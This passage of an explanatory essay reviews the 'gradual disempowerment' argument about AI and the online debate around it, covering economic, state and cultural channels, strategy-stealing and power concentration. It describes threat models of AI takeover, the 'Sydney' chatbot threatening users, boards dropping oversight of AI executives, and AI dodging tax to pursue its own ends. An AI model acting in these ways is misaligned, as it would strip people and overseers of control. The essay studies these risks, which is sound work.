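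Wiblin objected that the rest of the solar system has far more resources than the Earth, so machines could easily leave people some of it. Duvenaud replied that a single government might protect people as a city protects a forest full of monkeys, but that piecemeal growth always leaves somebody next door who would gain from taking a little more. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small rent for ever. This is probably the weakest part of the economic case, because the loss of property requires the state to stop protecting it, whereas the loss of wages follows from fairly ordinary assumptions.

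### The state

Governments depend on their citizens in many ways, of which Kulveit and colleagues emphasise three: taxes, security forces and law.

Taxes are the simplest example. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to pay. If most of its revenue comes from the profits of automated companies, that reason weakens, and so does the threat of a tax revolt.

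Security forces consist of people who can refuse orders. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers who had been sent to fire on crowds mutinied, and the tsar abdicated within days. Every ruler who depends on human soldiers and police has to worry about something similar. A ruler with automated forces would not, provided the machines obeyed, so better alignment of individual AI systems could weaken this protection.

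Law also ties institutions to people, though less obviously. People write laws and argue and decide cases, which gives them many small chances to bend the law towards what they think is fair. English juries in the eighteenth century often valued stolen goods at 39 shillings because stealing 40 shillings' worth from a house carried the death penalty. Automated courts might be quicker and more consistent, but they would leave less room for such mercy. If AI also drafted the laws, they could become too long and complicated for people to follow, let alone challenge.

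The main precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. Some rentier states provide generous services, but many give their people little say in how the country is run. This fits the argument well, because the government has the money to treat its citizens kindly but less need to listen to them.

The comparison has limits. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a stable democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still work, pay income tax and serve in the army, so the oil never removed the state's need for them. No other rentier state has done without people altogether either. Oil states are therefore only a partial test, and the effects could be much stronger if AI did remove that need. When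 Kulveit and colleagues posted the paper online, one reader said it should have had more historical cases of this kind, which seems right because so much of the argument depends on history.

A harder problem is that rulers have often needed people and still treated them terribly. Caribbean sugar planters depended on slaves, and North Korea's government depends on its people's labour today. Duvenaud said in the 80,000 Hours interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", which is hard to reconcile with either case unless he meant little more than that people who are needed will be kept alive. He made a more careful version of the claim in the same interview, arguing that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because freedom, private property and self-determination have been the most effective way to achieve growth.

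On this version, people benefit more when an economy needs them to be educated, take initiative and work willingly than when it needs only their physical labour. This explains slavery and North Korea better, and it makes AI look more threatening, because AGI would replace educated mental work. It is also harder to establish, because democracy spread for many reasons, including wars, religious ideas and political campaigning, and historians disagree about how much economic growth contributed.

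Relative disempowerment by a state could be quite comfortable. The government might still provide good hospitals and hold elections, while officials relied on AI for every decision that mattered and treated public opinion as a minor nuisance. Under absolute disempowerment, the state could take people's homes or imprison them, and they could not resist. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have already done such things while relying on people, and that this reliance eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. A state that ran without people could survive while neglecting those needs.

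### Culture

In the paper, culture covers beliefs, customs, stories and norms, which people pass on by copying one another. An idea can spread widely without being good for the people who hold it, as most diet fads do. But ideas that badly harm their human hosts have tended to die out, because hosts who die stop passing them on.

Duvenaud's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he described as believing in no violence and no sex. The example is imperfect, since only the sect's spiritual elite had to be celibate, and the Cathars disappeared mainly because the Pope launched a crusade against them in 1209 and inquisitors pursued the survivors. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, are a better example. Because they could grow only by conversion or adoption, their membership fell from several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful today.

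AI loosens this limit because ideas can also persist in AI systems and spread between them. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of "Sydney", the code name of a chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023. In long conversations, it produced declarations of love for a journalist and threats against other users. Microsoft quickly restricted it, but people had already posted the transcripts online, and later language models trained on them could still imitate the character.

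People drove much of the spread in this case by sharing transcripts they found entertaining or alarming. The episode shows that AI systems can store and reproduce a piece of culture, which is an important part of the argument, but not that culture can flourish among machines when no human is interested in it.

Duvenaud thinks that as AI systems act more independently and talk directly to one another, their norms become more likely to develop mostly apart from people, and could turn against them. He also expects people to spend so much time talking to AI that these conversations become one of the main ways of passing on culture. He said people used to fight over Wikipedia to control the accepted account of a controversial subject, and now they can fight over how ChatGPT presents it.

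He acknowledged that the old limit had already weakened. Societies are richer, so they can survive more bad ideas, and a single global culture has fewer rivals that might replace it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that culture is already drifting for this reason, with nobody in control. If so, AI would add to an existing problem.

Culture is also the clearest current example of a system that rewards what is bad for people. Viewers regret the hours they spend on short clickbait videos, and the creators know the videos are clickbait, but creators who make longer, more educational videos lose their audience. Giving every creator a perfectly aligned AI would not solve this, because each AI would help its owner compete for the same clicks. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise this point in the abstract of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version of their paper, where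 they warn that AI systems may "amplify existing misalignments".

If people's disempowerment in culture were only relative, they might have better films, jokes and even friendships than before, while contributing almost nothing to them. They would get most new moral and political ideas from machines. If the disempowerment were absolute, culture would lead people to harm themselves, for example by persuading them that they had no claim to the resources they lived on. They might not object, because the culture would also have shaped what they thought worth objecting to. This makes cultural disempowerment harder to recognise than losing a job or a vote. The cultural case is also the most speculative of the paper's three.

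### Why the systems might not correct one another

If machines took over the economy, people could vote for governments that shared out the proceeds. If a government stopped listening, they could withhold their labour or organise against it. Societies have often used one system to repair another. British reformers, for example, used public outrage and political pressure to win laws restricting child labour in factories. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to think such repairs would become harder.

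One system can influence another whether or not this serves human values. A company can use its profits to lobby a government or to advertise, and the money works equally well whether the company employs ten thousand people or none. When most profits came from firms that needed workers and customers, some of that influence served people indirectly. As firms come to need people less, it will increasingly serve other interests. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to seek laws and public attitudes that make it easier, and success would bring them more money to spend on influence.

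Relying on one system to protect people from another also makes them more dependent on the system that protects them. If the state has to make up for lost wages, far more depends on people keeping control of the state. If people hope strong cultural attitudes will restrain both the state and the economy, those attitudes have to withstand pressure from both. Each protection can work for a time, but it leaves people with fewer independent sources of power.

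People may also have nowhere to retreat to, because AI's low cost, speed and reliability appeal to ministries, newspapers and armies as much as to factories. In the past, people who lost power in one part of society could often build it in another that still needed them, as factory workers did through trade unions and political parties. If AI is better at almost everything, every part of society may come to need people less at about the same time.

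The spiral need not go downwards. Influence passes between the systems whether or not it serves human values, so it can carry good effects as easily as bad ones. A government that kept the loyalty of its people early on might use its power to protect their place in the economy and culture. The paper gives plausible reasons to expect the harmful effects to win, but it has no way to measure them against the good ones. Duvenaud similarly told 80,000 Hours that it was "not at all clear" whether, in the long run, AI would do more to strengthen harmful incentives or to help people see and resist them.

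#### A basic income from AI profits

Universal basic income, the most popular remedy for mass unemployment, shows how the burden shifts. Under this policy, the government regularly pays everyone, whether or not they work. Suppose it taxes automated companies and pays each citizen enough to live well. People can then buy coffee again, and firms have a reason to produce what people want. This relieves the economic problem and restores much of people's explicit influence as consumers.

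Basic income does not make anybody need citizens' work, and it reverses their financial relationship with the state. Most citizens now earn their own living and fund the government, but under a basic income the government would get its money elsewhere and support them. In effect, every country that adopted it would become a rentier state. Citizens could no longer pressure the government by striking or refusing to pay tax, while the government could pressure them by cutting their payments. Kulveit and colleagues write that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

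Elections would still exist, and voters who lived entirely on a basic income would care intensely about keeping it. Duvenaud thinks this could cause trouble. He told 80,000 Hours that if the only way to get richer were to persuade the government to give one's group more, many people would feel forced to become something like full-time activists. Politics would become more unstable, the stakes would rise, and governments would have a growing interest in finding ways to ignore the public. Pensioners already live largely on government payments and vote in large numbers, and governments treat them rather well, which a critic might cite as evidence against this view. They are a poor guide to a society in which nobody works, though, because they once worked themselves and have children and grandchildren who work now.

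The government would also have to decide who counts as a recipient, and any rule would favour whoever could produce the most eligible people. If every child received a full income, families who wanted many children could have them at everyone else's expense, and if digital copies of people qualified, one person might become thousands of recipients. The government would probably have to limit either reproduction or eligibility. Duvenaud thinks the best realistic outcome is a system of this kind with carefully thought-out rules, and he fears that people will settle on bad rules and be unable to change them.

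Even a generous and secure payment could leave people relatively disempowered. Paying every American $30,000 a year would cost about $10 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP today. If the economy then grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the same payment would be about 6% of GDP after ten years. It would become steadily easier to afford, but recipients' spending would direct a much smaller share of what the economy produced. The payment would have to grow as fast as the economy to keep their influence where it was.

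Giving people shares in the automated companies would avoid some of these problems, since dividends would not depend on a vote each year. But owners would still rely on courts and police to enforce their rights, and on the government not to tax the shares away. Duvenaud favours setting up such protections but thinks they would be more fragile than they look. In each case, people's security depends on whether they can control a state that does not need them, and the paper has not shown that they couldn't.

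### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

The last step in the argument, from a loss of influence to an existential catastrophe, is the most speculative. Many people have little influence over their government or economy now, and nobody calls this an existential catastrophe. To meet Bostrom's standard, the loss would also have to be drastic and permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more automation is not enough to show that AI could destroy humanity or its prospects, because people can depend on machines and still be able to change course. They would also have to permanently lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Which kinds of influence matter is partly a moral question, so economic data alone could not settle the issue.

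The argument that the loss would be permanent builds on the rest of the case. Workers whom nobody needs cannot strike, citizens without money or soldiers cannot easily rebel, and a culture largely made by machines may not encourage them to try. This is plausible if AI remains capable and reliable throughout. Jedlička observes that gradual scenarios, including this one, tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long halt or a series of serious failures might make people necessary again and give them a chance to bargain. AI's rapid progress since the paper came out makes a long halt look less likely, though it is weak evidence of what would happen over several decades.

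Humans need land, energy and food, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a disempowered humanity might lose access to them, which "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They do not estimate how probable this is, and they say little about how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden takeover. In the online discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that this relationship was "not very fleshed-out", and said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it would make a takeover more likely. The paper's conclusion does not depend on a takeover, but readers who find permanent decline implausible might still worry about gradual disempowerment for this reason.

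### The conference version

The original text had the subtitle *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. The ICML version, from July 2025, is only 11 pages and has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The authors link to both on their website and call the earlier text the full version.

The new title sounds like a stronger claim mostly because ICML has a separate track for papers that argue for a position, and their titles begin with "Position". In the abstract, Kulveit and colleagues still say only that the process "could lead to" an effectively irreversible loss of influence. The summary for general readers on the conference's website repeats the earlier statement that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, though they do suggest some partial remedies and ways of measuring the problem. Kulveit and colleagues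 evidently kept their main claim through peer review, but reviewers of a position paper judge whether it is well argued and worth discussing, and do not have to agree with it.

The earlier abstract described implicit alignment with human "interests", while the ICML abstract uses "preferences", as the six claims already did. People's preferences can conflict with their interests, as when a viewer keeps choosing videos that he later regrets watching. If alignment means satisfying preferences, then a culture that taught people to want whatever the machines provided would count as well aligned, even if those people had lost all control over their lives. It would count as a failure if alignment means serving people's interests, but then somebody would have to decide what those interests were.

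## The reply that people with faithful AI would not let it happen

Some alignment researchers accept that institutions treat people well partly because they need them, but doubt that losing this protection would be disastrous. They expect people to see the danger coming and to have AI systems loyal enough to help them avoid it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this case in the online discussion of the paper.

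Kulveit and colleagues wrote that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be sufficient. Greenblatt thought it probably would be, provided that the extra cost of alignment, which researchers call the alignment tax, was small. Most firms will accept a trustworthy system that needs 1% more computing power than an untrustworthy one. But if the trustworthy system does half as much work for the same money, firms that use it will lose to firms that don't. Greenblatt's claim therefore applies to a world where safe AI is roughly as cheap and capable as any other kind.

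Greenblatt admitted that he hadn't read the paper in detail, and one commenter complained that he had offered opinions without arguments. One of the paper's authors disagreed, saying that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. The arguments came in the long exchange that followed.

### The argument from advice

Greenblatt's case has five steps:

1. People do not want to end up dead or powerless, and this includes the people who run companies and governments.
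2. Developers will train capable AI systems to give advice, and people will ask them what would happen under various ways of governing AI.
3. If an honest system predicts that an arrangement would leave people with no power, they will choose a different one.
4. They will be able to do so because they keep formal control. Shareholders and citizens can vote, and whoever is in charge of an organisation will want the AI running it to be honest with them.
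5. If a few organisations escape control anyway, everyone else will have advisers to warn them and can use the courts or other means to contain the damage. The runaways would probably hold only part of the world's resources.

This can succeed even if people no longer do the work. A family that owns a vineyard can leave every decision to a manager and still collect the profits, and Greenblatt thinks people could treat AI-run companies the same way. For him the question is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". People don't need much public spirit either, since a shareholder who cares only about his own money has good reason to vote against a plan that would leave him with none.

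Greenblatt accepted that some people might ignore their advisers and that some institutions might deliberately mislead the public. But he could not believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for any advice before the organisations they ran had fooled them. He concluded that at least some people would keep their power.

This conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Greenblatt thought everyone might quickly lose their jobs, and he found it fairly plausible that conflict would kill more than half of humanity during the transition, even if misalignment were not a concern. He said the typical person should not find his view reassuring. He also made an exception for problems that people can solve only by acting together, and several of his critics focused on those.

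### Kosoy and Christiano on the production web

Greenblatt cited two earlier replies to Critch, who had told the story of the production web two years before his paper with Russell. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, thought the cause was ordinary misalignment, because the automated managers in the story were not pursuing their owners' goals. She did think that systems that faithfully served different users might still reach an outcome that all the users disliked, as when two countries arm against each other and neither becomes safer. Aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so any alignment tax would have to be small. Kosoy suspected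 that the tax could not be eliminated entirely, so aligned systems would need a considerable head start. But she found it plausible that solving alignment for single systems would also solve cooperation, because people could ask their aligned systems to design better ways of cooperating.

Paul Christiano asked exactly when an aligned company would do something its shareholders did not want. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate fully and reinvest heavily, but said this did not determine what would happen to the proceeds. He said an aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for factories. Christiano thought that looking after human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmological time. If companies or countries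 that saved less did lose out, he expected the harm to come through war or insecure property, and thought people should discuss treaties to prevent it.

Critch replied that the story had left out a step. At first the board meets regularly with the AI chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may hinder them.

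He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. If a system acts as its owner would wish in 9,999 decisions out of 10,000, its chance of getting a million in a row right is 0.9999 to the power of a million, effectively zero. This is a useful warning about small errors, but most of a good accountant's mistakes do not ruin the firm, and the warning matters only if mistakes add up faster than anyone corrects them.

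Christiano thought Critch's story supported his own view, because boards that give up some alignment for speed would have less reason to do so if alignment slowed their companies down less. Critch described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, and Christiano replied that they broadly agreed. They still disagreed about what young researchers should work on, since Critch thought bargaining among companies and countries needed them more. Their exchange shows how much Greenblatt's argument depends on his condition about cost, because no board would have a reason to stop checking up on an AI chief executive if checking were free.

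### Copying the competition

Good advice is of little use to people who lack the resources to act on it. Christiano's argument, which he called strategy-stealing, was that people who start with most of the world's resources could expect to keep them.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to competition with misaligned AI. The assumption is that whatever such an AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount. Their influence also has to be flexible, meaning useful for many purposes,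 as money and computing power are, because people have not yet decided what future they want.

Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and copy whatever it does. All 100 parties would then be in the same position, and each could expect to end up with 1% on average, so people together could expect to keep 99%. The groups would not need a treaty, but they would need aligned AI, because otherwise the misaligned AI could outthink them, and people cannot copy that advantage by themselves.

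Greenblatt applied this to ordinary owners of capital. If AI makes expert representation very cheap, a capable system can look after each owner's interests, and those who save can expect to keep roughly the share they started with. He added that people must be able to survive weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases. He was optimistic about achieving this within a year or two of having vastly superhuman AI.

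Christiano called strategy-stealing an assumption because it can fail, and he discussed many ways it might. For example, a misaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equally frightening threat to make in return. People also care about things other than the distant future. If they invested only a tenth of their resources in that future while the machines invested everything, the ratio would be 9.9 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, and the machines' share would rise from 1% to about 9%. Christiano thought people would suffer this disadvantage only once, and that a majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers. But if people live off the returns on their investments while the machines reinvest theirs, the machines' share keeps rising.

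Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment, raised a different difficulty. People might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and an AI that deferred to them would not correct their mistakes. Christiano replied that an owner would not have to understand the strategy. The owner would want something more like "make me money", along with making sure he stayed in control of the company and its profits. This answer is reasonable if the AI can tell what staying in control would mean to the owner, who may never have thought about it.

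The history of wealthy families is also a little discouraging. Another commenter pointed to arguments that owners of capital find it hard to keep their share as the economy grows and technology changes. Duvenaud's English aristocrats could have copied the industrialists, and a few profited from industry. The Duke of Bridgewater, for example, built a canal to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. Greenblatt could fairly say that if every aristocrat had had a brilliant adviser, more of them would have done the same.

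### Whom the advisers would answer to

Kulveit thought Greenblatt was wrong about who would be using AI. Companies, states and other organisations, rather than individuals, develop, own and run most of it. These organisations have their own ways of preserving themselves and serve people less well than they appear to. If AI systems were aligned to them, they could grow stronger at people's expense and might stay powerful for longer than people did.

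Greenblatt conceded that people would be in trouble if they literally aligned all AI to something like a charity's mission. But he thought anyone running an organisation would be too savvy to hand it over to such an AI. They would tell the AI to follow their own instructions, because doing otherwise would be a "crazily disempowering move".

Kulveit thinks even chief executives and prime ministers have less control than this suggests. They largely serve the institutions they lead, and in return get some of the power, status and money. Much of this bargain is unconscious, so a leader can sincerely believe in whatever the institution needs. A prime minister who asked an AI how to stay in office might well get excellent advice on pleasing her party, the finance ministry and the press, and end up with no more freedom than before.

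This seems a fair description of many leaders today, but they are constrained partly because they depend on people who can refuse orders. Obedient AI staff would remove that check, so leaders might control their institutions more firmly. Competition between institutions would still limit what they could do. Kulveit's reply therefore gives a good reason to doubt that ordinary people would have the most capable AI on their side, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would be in charge.

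He also doubted that anyone was seriously trying to align current AI systems to individuals. Commercial chatbots partly support his view. They help individuals, but within the developer's rules, and businesses that build products on them can usually add rules of their own.

### Advice that people cannot use

Duvenaud was more sympathetic to Greenblatt. He agreed that solving single-system alignment might be sufficient, and that a truly aligned AI would look for a way out of what he called a multipolar trap, where each competitor acts sensibly but all of them end up worse off. He worried about how much sacrifice this would require. If coordination requires little, people might be fine, but if it requires a lot, they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

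Two banks' AI advisers might warn them that dismissing the last human managers would leave nobody able to check the books. Each bank would still lose customers if it alone kept its managers. The advisers could propose an agreement, probably a better one than people could draft, but both banks would have to sign it and somebody would have to enforce it.

Greenblatt's main answer was that people can keep control without coordinating. A bank with no human managers still has human owners, and their AI can protect their stake. This kind of protection works better for money than for things people share. He accepted that unrestrained industry might destroy most of the natural world, but doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was boiling the oceans.

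To show what he meant by aligning a civilisation, Duvenaud imagined a government that adopts a slightly superhuman AGI for its own use. Officials disagree over whether it should put world peace or the national interest first, and they compromise on muddled instructions. Factions then compete to edit the instructions, until the system ends up promoting the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that this could cause an existential catastrophe if infighting left the AI with goals seriously at odds with humanity's, but he does not seem to have regarded it as successful alignment.

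A government might also forbid the most useful advice. Someone replying to Greenblatt jokingly imagined a polite and wise assistant that tells a user he is gradually losing power and that only massive reform of the government would help. The assistant says it cannot advise him on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems loyal to the government are watching it, and offers him some mental health advice instead. This fits Duvenaud's expectation that states will want AI that never refuses their orders. Citizens of a democracy can lawfully campaign for massive reform, so to block advice on it the government would have to ban much more than help with crimes. In a dictatorship the scene is easy to imagine, and Greenblatt's argument would mainly protect the people who wrote the rules.

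Duvenaud said that for two years he had asked many people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like in any detail. Hardly anyone had thought about it nearly as much as Greenblatt. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which barely covered power, the state or what people would do after AGI. Greenblatt agreed that people at these companies generally don't think carefully about such questions. That weakens his case a little, since somebody would have to build the representatives he hopes people will have.

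### Wisdom that people lack

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, was undecided. He agreed with Greenblatt when he felt optimistic, but when he felt pessimistic he believed in what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies people's preferences will not give them wisdom they lack.

Religious fundamentalists who hear that an AI system talks people out of their faith will not use it. Other people may choose whichever system flatters them. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. In early 2020, American rules kept most laboratories from using their own COVID tests, and no official would have needed an AI to see that more testing was desirable. Byrnes suspected that officials had asked which procedure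 applied, or which decision was least likely to embarrass them, and an AI could have answered those questions perfectly without improving matters.

These examples show that good advice often fails to help the public. They are less damaging to Greenblatt's claim about people with power, because it only requires those people to be wise about keeping their power, and they already have a lot of experience with that. Chávez's economic policy did great harm to Venezuelans, but he remained president until he died.

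Byrnes also questioned an inference he found in Christiano's work, that if people end up miserable or dead, their AI must have been misaligned. People's wishes conflict. Someone may want to live a long time and also never to question a cherished belief, and an AI could faithfully respect the second wish until doing so killed them. Developers could build AI that gave more weight to the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. But then the wisdom would come from the developers, and the AI would be changing people by design, which makes it harder to say that people remain in control. Kulveit had similar doubts, since working out the implications of conflicting values might lead almost anywhere. He admitted that present-day AI systems already do something like this, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

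Another commenter used strategy-stealing to argue that the loss might be huge but not total. If only 1% of people listened to good advice, humanity might still keep 1% of the control it could have had. Byrnes answered that a minority of sensible people is sometimes not enough. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. This is probably his best point, because it also holds when many of the people involved are wise.

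### A single delay or a permanent handicap

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, disagreed with Greenblatt about how well the world works now. He saw corruption, coercion and failures of coordination everywhere, and expected AI to make them worse. He also thought competition would leave no time for advice. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argued, an organisation that waits days for people to make a thoughtful decision will not survive. He expected leaders who feel powerful while handing more and more decisions to AI to push out leaders who hesitate.

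Krueger offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and only the more powerful one survives the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same order but adds that its human members must stay in charge. He predicted that Team A would survive, with its human members no longer in power.

Greenblatt asked why there could be only one survivor, and why Team B's restriction should put it at much of a disadvantage. If alignment is solved, Team B's AI can pursue power just as Team A's does, use a tiny fraction of its resources to keep people alive, and let them decide later what to do with the rest. Even if the winner took everything, Team B would have an almost 50% chance of winning.

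He then supposed that alignment was not solved. Team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and it spends an extra month on safety. To win, it must start more than a month ahead, and the probability of that is 2/6. If the extra month has a 50% chance of solving the problem, Team B wins and keeps control with a probability of 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of its original chance. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this example caution greatly reduces Team B's chance without eliminating it. Greenblatt added that if Team B lost, the problem would be a rival's misaligned AI, not gradual disempowerment.

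He thought they disagreed mainly about whether the alignment tax was something people pay once or have to keep paying. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let H be the resources that people control and M those that machines control for themselves. If M grows faster than H by a rate g each year, then after t years

H/M = (H₀/M₀)e^(−gt)

where H₀ and M₀ are the starting amounts. Suppose that people start with 99% of the total. A one-time cost that destroyed half of their resources would still leave them with about 98%. If they instead grew 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the machines, the machines would catch up after about 460 years. With a gap of 10 points, it would take 46 years.

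Krueger had reasons to expect caution to remain a competitive disadvantage. Even if a system is aligned, people need strong evidence before they can responsibly trust it, and he expected this evidence to remain very expensive. People willing to go ahead because a system seems aligned would keep beating those who waited for the evidence. An obedient AI might also tell its owner that it could build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner might say yes. After seven such choices, the chance that every successor was aligned would be less than half. Greenblatt's view is more plausible if each aligned system makes the next one easier to align, and Krueger's if every new generation brings fresh risks and nobody can wait without falling behind.

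Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of today's GDP, and said the cost would fall as the economy grew. A critic replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take closer to 100%. He compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends $5,000 on a person and the rest on five AI workers, while the other employs ten AI workers and eventually drives the first out of business. Greenblatt did not dispute this. He was claiming only that some people could stay in control and cheaply support everybody else.

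### Three meanings of "aligned"

The participants often used "aligned" in different senses. An AI system might be aligned because it:

- obeys its developer, or the organisation that deploys it;
- serves its user's considered interests, meaning what the user would want after learning the facts and thinking carefully; or
- serves humanity as a whole.

A pension company might give a customer an AI adviser. If the adviser obeys the company, it may recommend the company's own expensive fund. If it serves the customer's considered interests, it will recommend a cheaper one. If it serves humanity, it may advise him against a profitable fund whose factories poison other people's water. Another of Critch's readers pointed out that the customer may live next to one of those factories, in which case raising the value of his shares isn't even good for him.

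Kulveit and colleagues claim that society can drift even if every system does what its designers intend. For this claim, an aligned system need only obey its developer. A surveillance system that does exactly what a dictator ordered is aligned in this sense, but it does not protect the people it watches.

Greenblatt stated his condition in the same terms, as alignment with the designers' intentions, but his argument needs AI that serves its user's considered interests. An adviser that merely obeyed its developer would hide whatever the developer wanted hidden. The two kinds of alignment coincide if developers intend to serve their users, but differ when a developer, or a government pressuring one, wants something else. Christiano was more explicit, telling Dai in the discussion of his post that he normally used "preferences" for what people would want on reflection, not for what they say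 when asked. Another reader still found the discussion confusing, and counted six ways in which a preference could be short-term or long-term. Kosoy spoke of the goals of each system's user or owner, which is close to the user's considered interests.

Byrnes's objection applies most directly to AI that follows people's immediate wishes. If "aligned" already means serving people's considered interests, he has to argue instead that people will not build such systems or will refuse to use them. His example of the fundamentalists suggests that some would refuse. Duvenaud's worry about coordination still applies even if everyone has an ideal adviser. Krueger's worry about competition does too, provided that keeping people in charge is a lasting disadvantage.

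If every powerful system served humanity, an existential catastrophe through gradual disempowerment would be almost impossible by definition. Critch and Krueger came close to this sense of alignment in 2020, when they judged the machine economy by whether humanity could survive it. Neither side assumes that anyone will achieve alignment in this sense. Kosoy noted that aligning even one system to several users raises extra technical problems, such as how to balance their goals.

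*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if developers align AI to "a given user and developer", because people would voluntarily give it more and more power. This is plausible if the AI simply carries out requests. If it also looked after its users' considered interests, it would warn them, and the paper would have to explain why the warnings failed.

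Even an AI adviser that serves its user perfectly can protect only what the user already has. It might explain clearly to a worker with no savings how he was losing his influence, without being able to give him any means of keeping it. Greenblatt's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that everyone will lose control than against the claim that most people will. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, and Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise thought that the more convincing versions of the story involve misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.

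## The view that a few people would gain power instead of everyone losing it

Tom Davidson, who also studies how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, accepts that most people might lose their influence in roughly the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he doubts that everyone would. If the people who own and direct AI systems stay in control of them, the influence that others lose will pass to them, concentrating power in a small group.

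Davidson's main claim in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* was that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He could imagine coherent stories in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment, but guessed that these were ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He called his response very rough and had spent only a couple of days on the paper he was responding to.

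This ratio doesn't measure how likely either risk is. If the larger risk were 20%, the smaller one would be 2%, which is still a lot for a permanent loss of human control. David Krueger complained that Davidson held gradual disempowerment to too high a standard by asking whether it was as plausible as a coup or an AI takeover. Krueger thought it only had to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson edited his summary to add a qualification.

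Kulveit objected to the other half of the claim. He thought there were convincing versions of gradual disempowerment that needed no misalignment and did not leave a few people in charge, if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson disagreed even under that definition, so the two were not just using the word differently, as many others in the debate were.

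Davidson did think the paper had identified a new way for power to become concentrated. Unlike the leaders of a coup, the owners of AI companies might come to dominate society without planning to, just by letting markets operate while everyone else's work lost its value.

### Who would receive the income

Kulveit and colleagues argued that people will lose economic influence as they lose their wages. Davidson replied that the money firms stop paying workers goes by default to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI invest it for them, much as rich people now use fund managers. Only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, so he agreed that economic power would become very unequal.

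His argument covers AI systems whether or not they earn wages. If they earn none, all income goes to owners. If they are paid, competition could push their wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because anyone can add AI workers by building more computers, and the systems would then have nothing left to save. If they still earned well, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people.

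A critic thought the second step's reasoning would also apply to companies, which compete and spend most of their revenue on expenses. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage, and the critic thought some AI systems could do the same. Davidson conceded that AI systems' wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but he expected them to come close. The critic also doubted that taxing AI systems would be easy, since they could form organisations that blur the line between consumption and investment. For example, a new data centre might be equipment for serving customers or something the AI wanted for itself. Davidson called this a distinctive way for AI to shift the economy towards its own preferences while avoiding tax.

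He also asked why AI would own capital. Competition might force an owner to stop supervising his AI, but not to give the AI the profits. This is a good question, and the paper doesn't answer it adequately. People might grant AI property rights out of sympathy, as Davidson suggested, but that would be a political choice.

Davidson also expected wealth to protect people's influence over culture. AI might produce most films and news, but people would still choose and pay for them. Those who became addicted to harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. Kulveit thought this took people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence American political debate and even what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that this comparison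 leaves out people's ownership of the AI systems producing the culture. But that ownership helps the owners more than the audience, and a handful of companies might still shape what the audience wants.

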